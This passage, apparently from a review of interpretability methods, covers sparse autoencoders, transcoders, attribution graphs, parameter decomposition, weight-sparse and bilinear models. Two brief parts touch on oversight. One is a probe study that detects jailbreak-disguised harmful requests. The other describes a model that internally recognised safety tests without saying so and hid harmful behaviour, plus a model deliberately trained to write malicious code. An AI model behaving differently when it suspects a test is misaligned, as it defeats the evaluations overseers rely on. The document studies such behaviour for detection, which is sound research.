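A small error does not guarantee that any of these substitutes is faithful to the model. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's, and the two would give different outputs on unusual inputs.

The researchers tested this by making the same change in the model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew rapidly over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the model.

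Some of the interventions on individual prompts are also weaker tests than they seem. The usual procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final answer, such as a change to "Sacramento".

Another problem is that a transcoder uses a different formula from the layer it replaces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to connect what is learned from the transcoder to the layer's actual weights, which is one reason they split up the weights themselves.

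### Features that split

A dictionary can also split a concept into features that are too specific, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so a feature for American cities might be active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

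A smaller dictionary reduces splitting and has more general features, but it captures less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this trade-off by grouping features by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

Narrow features are easy to mislabel, too. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" gets a high score from a common automatic test, although it is far too broad. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their own labels when they studied addition, because they could run every sum of two numbers below 100. They had concluded from examples in ordinary text that one feature meant a sum ends in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

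### Does training find the same dictionary twice?

If SAEs recovered the features a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

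Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a milder result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

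The unstable features were individually less important. They were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Yet together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise.

A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. One SAE might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and weighted sums of either set can reach every point in the space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by Gerasimov and colleagues' rule none of the three features reappears. Where this happens in a real model, the region may be a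 sound finding while the individual features depend partly on chance in training.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions were far more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while its close relative BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

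The same researchers then restricted the training of SAEs on real language models. They froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from where they started. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. These scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found a model's own features.

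However, at least some of the sparse structure comes from the model's training rather than from the SAE. Farnik et al., in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained SAEs so that each output feature of a layer depends on few input features. This dependence was sparser in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights.

### Comparison with simpler tools

Imperfect features could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAE features help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They expected SAEs to do well on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

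An ordinary linear probe trained on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features handled new examples of familiar kinds but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions lacked some of the relevant information.

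In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for other settings where SAEs should have an advantage, such as spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. SAEs often looked promising at first, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but the improvements kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong method to compare against.

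Smith and colleagues did not think their result alone justified a change of direction, but together with similar findings elsewhere, it led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. These studies tested whether SAEs help with specific tasks, not whether they help people understand a model. Still, if SAEs had isolated the concepts a model uses, it would be surprising for them to detect harmful intent so poorly when a single direction in the same activations was enough to detect it.

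### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs and transcoders reply that these tools are mainly useful for exploration, where ordinary probes help little. Smith and colleagues accept part of this argument. Using SAE probes, they quickly found that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. They fixed the data before training the linear probes, which may have made the linear probes look better. But they thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

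Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an attribution graph to trace the rhyme back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. They had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word, because a language model produces one token at a time.

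They then suppressed these features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only if they did it at the line break token. A probe could also have detected the planned word, but only if someone had thought to look for it there.

Anthropic's researchers found similar surprises with the Jacobian lens. During safety tests, its lists included words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model's output gave no hint that it had recognised a test. Removing the directions for these words sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. In a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a reviewer invited by Anthropic expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example as a way to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

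Other researchers can look for more such cases, because several groups have built their own versions of attribution graphs for open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. An experiment on the original model can confirm that a mechanism found this way exists, but showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised or planned a word that the transcoder had no feature for.

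## Can the weights themselves be split into readable parts?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders do not show how a model's own weights produce its computations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, likens activations to a model's thoughts and notes that reading them does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

Calculating the weights between features is not enough to make a network's weights readable, because many of the calculated weights may be interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have this problem, because they would still have to share the residual stream.

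Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Because these parts make up the network's own weights, anyone who works out what one does can change or remove it.

### Two ways to split one matrix

Take the layer

*y*₁ = 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂,  *y*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

Its matrix has the rows (4, −2) and (2, 2). It is the sum of a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) and another with the rows (3, −3) and (0, 0). Both of these have rank one, which means that all their rows are multiples of a single row. A rank-one matrix reads one number from the input and writes it along one direction in the output, so we can also write the layer as

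(*y*₁, *y*₂) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × (1, 2) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) × (3, 0)

For the input (2, 2), the first part reads 4 and writes (4, 8). The second part reads 0 and writes nothing, so we could delete all or half of it and the output would still be (4, 8). For the input (3, 1), the second part reads 2 and adds (6, 0), so the layer needs both parts.

The same matrix has many other splits, such as

(*y*₁, *y*₂) = *x*₁ × (4, 2) + *x*₂ × (−2, 2)

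This split needs both parts for (2, 2), but for (1, 0) it needs only one, while the earlier split needs two. The earlier split gives shorter explanations if the two inputs are usually equal, and this split gives shorter ones if usually only one input is nonzero. We can't choose between the splits from the weights alone, so parameter decomposition also uses the inputs the network receives.

The method differs from singular value decomposition in two other ways. It can split a matrix into more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. It also measures whether a part is needed by the part's effect on the network's final output, so a part also counts as unneeded if a later ReLU removes its entire contribution.

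### From attributions to adversarial removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered to the output, then trained the *k* highest-scoring parts to reproduce the output on their own.

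Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) described three problems with this method. Each part took up as much memory as the whole network. The method found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings, including *k*, and researchers seldom know in advance how many parts an input needs. And slopes are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

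Their stochastic version uses rank-one parts, each confined to one weight matrix. For every part and input, a small trained network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the part that has to stay. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and trains the parts to keep the original network's output the same. The lower a part's importance, the more it can shrink, down to nothing at an importance of 0. This version recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two that were too difficult for the first version.

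Bushnaq and colleagues found that language model decompositions trained with random removals could perform well on average even though some combinations of removals made the output worse than random guessing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the most damaging removals and trains the parts to withstand them.

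### Four requirements

For one matrix with the parts *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the method runs the network with

*W*′ = *m*₁*P*₁ + *m*₂*P*₂ + …,  *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

Here *g* is a part's causal importance on the current token, and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, the part runs at 65% of its strength. The multipliers *m* are called masks. Five loss terms enforce four requirements:

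| Requirement | Loss terms |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the original weights | The squared size of whatever the parts leave out |
| Each input needs few parts | The sum of *g*ᵖ over all parts |
| Any set of unneeded parts can go | The change in the model's output with random values of *r*, and the change with the most damaging values a search can find |
| Each part is simple | An extra penalty on parts that many tokens need |

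To meet the first requirement exactly, the method adds one more part per matrix, which contains whatever the other parts leave out. This remainder always has an importance of 0, so the network must also work without it.

In the second requirement, the exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, an importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 0.4 instead of 0.01, which makes the method less likely to rate many parts as slightly important.

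The terms for the third requirement measure the change in output as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. The search for damaging values of *r* works like training in reverse, adjusting it step by step to increase the divergence.

Limiting each part to rank one keeps it fairly simple, but a rank-one part can still combine two unrelated jobs. For example, two parts that write in the same direction can merge into one, even if they read very different things. The frequency penalty discourages this by multiplying the number of tokens that need a part by roughly the logarithm of that number. A part needed on 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,480, while two parts needed on 250 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 3,990, so splitting the merged part lowers the penalty.

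### Why removal must work in every combination

A decomposition can explain nothing and still pass an easier test, which requires only that the network still works when all the unneeded parts are removed at once. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so it computes *y* = 3*x*, and its data contain a thousand different inputs. We invent a thousand parts, each with a weight of 3, and say that each input needs only its own part. We then add one more part with a weight of −2,997, which no input needs. The parts add up to 3, and each input's part alone gives the right output, but the decomposition is only a lookup table with one part per input.

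The stricter rule excludes it. If an input needs only its own part, keeping any of the others should not change the output. But keeping one of them makes the weight 6 and doubles the output. The rule also excludes cancelling parts such as 3*x* and −3*x*, because removing only one of them changes the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues want this rule mainly because it lets them combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's answer to one prompt, and another set explains its answer to a second. If unneeded parts do no harm when present, a network built from both sets will handle both prompts. In principle, researchers could extend this from single prompts to whole behaviours, and eventually to the whole model. Attribution graphs built from transcoder features don't guarantee that explanations can be combined in this way.

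### A language model in 38,912 parts

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a large collection of text, then split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. By the end of training, 9,972 of these were still in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%.

The network that predicts the importances is roughly eight times the size of the model, with about 540 million weights implied by its published dimensions. It also takes the whole text as input, including tokens after the current one. The parts are pieces of the model's own matrices, but this second network, which nobody has interpreted, predicts when each one matters.

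To measure how much of the model the parts capture, the researchers used pretraining compute recovered. They look up the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the decomposed version. If that was after 10% of the training, the decomposition recovers 10%. The measure is demanding because loss falls quickly at first and very slowly later, so even a tiny increase can undo much of the training. The results below leave out the remainder:

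| Parts in place | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

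The fourth row is the most relevant to the claim that 205 parts per token are enough. With those parts alone, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they did not train for this case directly, and that doing so could have produced a nearly perfect score without capturing more of the model's computation.

They also note that OpenAI's sparse autoencoder recovered only 10% on GPT-4, even though it replaced just one layer, while they decomposed every layer of their model. But the measure depends on how efficiently each model used its training compute, and the two models are very different in size, so the comparison isn't very informative.

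### Where the lead over transcoders disappears

For a closer comparison, the researchers trained transcoders on the same four-layer model and used them to replace all its MLP layers at once. With a similar number of active parts or features, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than either ordinary or cross-layer transcoders. This held for three ways of counting the active parts or features.

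However, the comparison gave parameter decomposition an advantage, because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, parameter decomposition lost its lead. In the most closely matched tests, one set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

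But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received the output of the preceding transcoders. Transcoders trained on each other's outputs failed when given the original activations, because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. That stability is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss in one test, since a faithful substitute for a layer should work whatever happens in the other layers.

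The researchers also tested for feature splitting by running the method with half, twice and four times as many parts available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972), whereas the transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had. In a second test, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for parameter decomposition.

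The second test is less convincing, because parts from separate runs often don't match. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting values, the average cosine similarity between each part's write direction and its closest match was 0.48, just below the 0.5 that counted as a match in the splitting test. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Still, anyone hoping to find a single correct set of parts would want different runs to agree more often.

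### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition works on attention matrices as it does on any others, so it can help explain the attention proportions, which were taken as given in the original attribution graphs. An attention score depends on a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. If we split the query and key matrices into parts, the score becomes a sum of contributions from pairs of parts, one from each matrix.

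In the model's second layer, one pair of query and key parts accounts for much of the attention to the previous token and the ones just before it. The query part is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, and both have weights in several heads. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Someone studying one head at a time would have seen several partial versions of the same mechanism.

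Another query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and interacts with a key part that responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", and each part is spread across more than one attention head.

### Six parts or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that keeps this probability high when the rest are gone. They found six, which form two pathways:

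1. Two parts in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". Two attention parts in the last layer then carry the information that the word is female to the position of "lost", where it raises the score of "her".
2. Two parts in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and raise the score of pronouns that could follow it.

With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The small circuit also works for "The lady lost". But it does better than the full model, which is a reason to doubt that it explains how the model works. When the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

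They then repeated the selection, requiring the circuit to withstand such combinations. The new circuit had 150 parts, including nearly all of the original six. Under adversarial removal, the probability of "her" was 0.443, still below the model's own, so the 150 parts do not capture everything. The researchers explain that the original six parts are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress other computations that favour other words. They traced the strongest pathways through the larger circuit and did not try to explain the rest.

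The six-part circuit still helps us understand the original model. Removing the attention part that writes towards "her" from that model changes its top prediction to "his". The researchers also found a six-part circuit for "The prince lost", and it predicted "his" when they ran it on the princess sentence. This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman. But the six parts are only a summary of the main route, and anyone who mistakes them for the whole mechanism would badly underestimate how much of the model is involved.

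Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the literature on circuits has this problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once. The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small similarly looked sound until they searched for the most damaging sets of heads.

Even the larger circuit does not fully explain how the weights compute the answer. Its arrows come from slopes measured on one prompt, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. In an MLP layer, many parts can feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response depends on their sum. The researchers roughly measured how often parts interact this way and found signs that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they have not yet described those interactions.

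### Editing one part by hand

If a part does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers found several parts in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these parts with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". Linking every colon to "o" would not have worked, since most colons are not part of emoticons.

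They compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that trains a small correction to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers had also chosen a task for which they knew the model had specialised parts. The experiment shows that people can use a part's description to make a predictable change, but not that this is a better way to edit models.

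### How much robustness is enough?

The decomposition's main weakness is that it does not fully meet its own third requirement. The longer the search for damaging removals runs, the more the output changes:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, removing parts that are unneeded according to the method does more damage than replacing the whole model with this uniform one.

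Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little noise. Suppose a thousand unused circuits each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to some value. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3. But a search can remove only the negative ones, which leaves about 5. A method that had to withstand this would need to count all thousand circuits as important on every input, even though the network isn't meaningfully using them.

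To limit this, the test makes the search use the same values of *r* for a whole batch of text. The search can then find faults that affect many inputs, but can't easily fit *r* to the noise on a single input. The researchers suggest that a decomposition should withstand whatever removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

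The reply is a convincing argument against demanding perfection, but it does not excuse the results in the table. Those tests used the same values across 128 sequences, so noise on individual inputs is unlikely to explain a divergence of 40. The researchers expect much greater robustness to be possible. Until someone achieves it, nobody knows whether explanations of single prompts can be combined as the method is meant to allow.

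The decomposition also leaves out the embedding matrix, which contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The model uses this matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens. And the model is tiny by current standards, with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3.

### Larger models

The adversarial method did badly in its first independent test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B (about eight billion parameters), and compared it with the paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition.

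To see whether the parts were interpretable, they showed a language model four pieces of text on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the intruder. They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the effect was confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
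| Intruder found, adversarial method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder found, Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of removal, adversarial method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of removal, Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time, and removing random parts has a precision of 1. On the two larger models, the adversarial method's parts scored about the same as chance on interpretability, and removing them was no more precise than removing random parts. Ignoring parts with low importance, which had helped Bushnaq and colleagues in their own intruder tests, made little difference.

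This result suggests that the method won't scale without changes, though the test isn't decisive, because the method's developers designed it to decompose a whole network and did not tune it for these models. Cao and colleagues think one reason it scales poorly is that it learns mainly from the model's final output, which is a weak guide to what a matrix many layers earlier is doing. Their own method instead compares the parts' combined output with the output of the matrix itself. It also trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the parts and assigns each part one of the autoencoder's features, so the part is on only when that feature is active.

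They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once and found parts that correspond to steps in the indirect-object circuit. In one of these steps, a head helps steer later heads away from the repeated name. Removing one query part and one key part from the weights largely suppressed the head's attention pattern behind this step.

Cao and colleagues dropped the loss terms that make the parts add up to the original weights and withstand removal in different combinations, because those terms had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their parts are easier to interpret in large models, but dropping the terms removed the safeguards against lookup tables and parts that cancel each other out. Their method is also closer to a transcoder, which they show is a special case of it. So far, no method has produced parts of a large model that are both easy to interpret and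 robust to removal in any combination.

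## Can a network be trained to be readable from the start?

Researchers can restrict a network's training so that its computations stay simple, instead of decoding the network after it is trained. Elhage and colleagues considered this in 2022 but expected a large model without superposition to perform much worse. In later experiments, the drawbacks of several restrictions ranged from negligible to a thousandfold increase in computing.

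### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has a weight for every number in the residual stream, which gives it hundreds or thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. This makes it harder for a neuron to combine unrelated jobs and for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

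Their models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the share kept shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. The researchers also set all but about a quarter of the activations at each point to zero.

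They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into small nodes, such as a single neuron or a single number inside an attention head, and gave each node a switch. A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training text. An optimisation procedure set the switches to keep both the model's errors and the number of active nodes low. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

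The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
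2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

To see how the head finds the opening mark, suppose the first neuron is 1 there and 0 at 49 other tokens, and the head multiplies this by 10 to get its scores. Since *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000 and *e*⁰ is 1, the opening mark gets 22,000/(22,000 + 49) of the attention, or 99.8%. If the second neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head passes on almost exactly 1 or −1.

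This explanation goes down to individual weights, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is made up of whole attention heads. The quotation circuit is one of three that the researchers chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in this explanation. Some of its nodes don't keep a single meaning on ordinary code.

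Another of the three circuits let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. Python lists can contain other lists, so the model must output either one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. This average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

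### The cost of sparse weights

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, so added size can recover some of the lost ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey.

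The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other units perform about 60 trillion. Sparse models can't use the fast units well because their nonzero weights are scattered irregularly among zeros. Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models could not be as efficient as dense ones even on hardware designed for them, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

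### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits could also find circuits that did not reflect how the model worked.

Drori tested the search on a nonsense task in which the sentence had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. So with enough nodes to choose from, the search can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

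Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In all the sentences used for the search, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they had been choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

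Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. Drori's version set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits, so the criticism applies less directly to the original results. Still, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing sets of nodes chosen at random or chosen to cause damage, as in parameter decomposition.

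### Single weights and single neurons

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short description of those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". The description passed only if restoring the weight just where it applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The description also had to hold up on new text.

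| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but most of the weights that remain still have no reliable description. Even a reliable description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

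Restricting activations instead of weights can make neurons easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their values on any token. Descriptions of 100 of these neurons correctly predicted whether they would be active on a new piece of text 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

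### Bridges to an ordinary model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary, dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder from the dense model to the sparse one and a decoder back. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's residual stream.

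Training penalises errors in the bridges' translation between the sparse and dense models. It also runs hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other, and penalises any difference between the hybrid's output and the dense model's. This encourages each layer of the sparse model to do the same work as the corresponding layer of the dense one.

The researchers tested the bridges on a small dense model with four layers. They gave it code containing a double quote, changed the sparse model's value for the type of quote, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a value that represents whether a line should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose less steeply.

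These results show that the two models represent some of the same properties in ways the bridge can translate, but not that the dense model processes those properties with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest that, if bridges work on larger models, training them only on a narrow kind of text, such as cases of deception, would save much of the computation.

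### Multiplying instead of switching

Bilinear layers keep all their weights and replace the non-linearity. Where an ordinary MLP layer uses ReLU, a bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write it as

*h* = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*),  *y* = *Ph*

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. A single hidden unit of this kind can compute exclusive-or, because (*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The ReLU network needed three formulas for this.

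Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. We can collect the weights of these products in a matrix *Q*. For one output, let *p*ₐ be its weight from hidden unit *a*, and let *w*ₐ and *v*ₐ be that unit's rows in *W* and *V*. Then

*y* = Σₐ *p*ₐ(*w*ₐ · *x*)(*v*ₐ · *x*) = *x*ᵀ*Qx*,  *Q* = Σₐ *p*ₐ*w*ₐ*v*ₐᵀ

The entry of *Q* in row 1 and column 2 multiplies *x*₁*x*₂, and so does the entry in row 2 and column 1. Only their sum matters, so we can make the two equal without changing the output. The matrix is then symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are these directions, scaled to length 1, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of stretching (the eigenvalues), then

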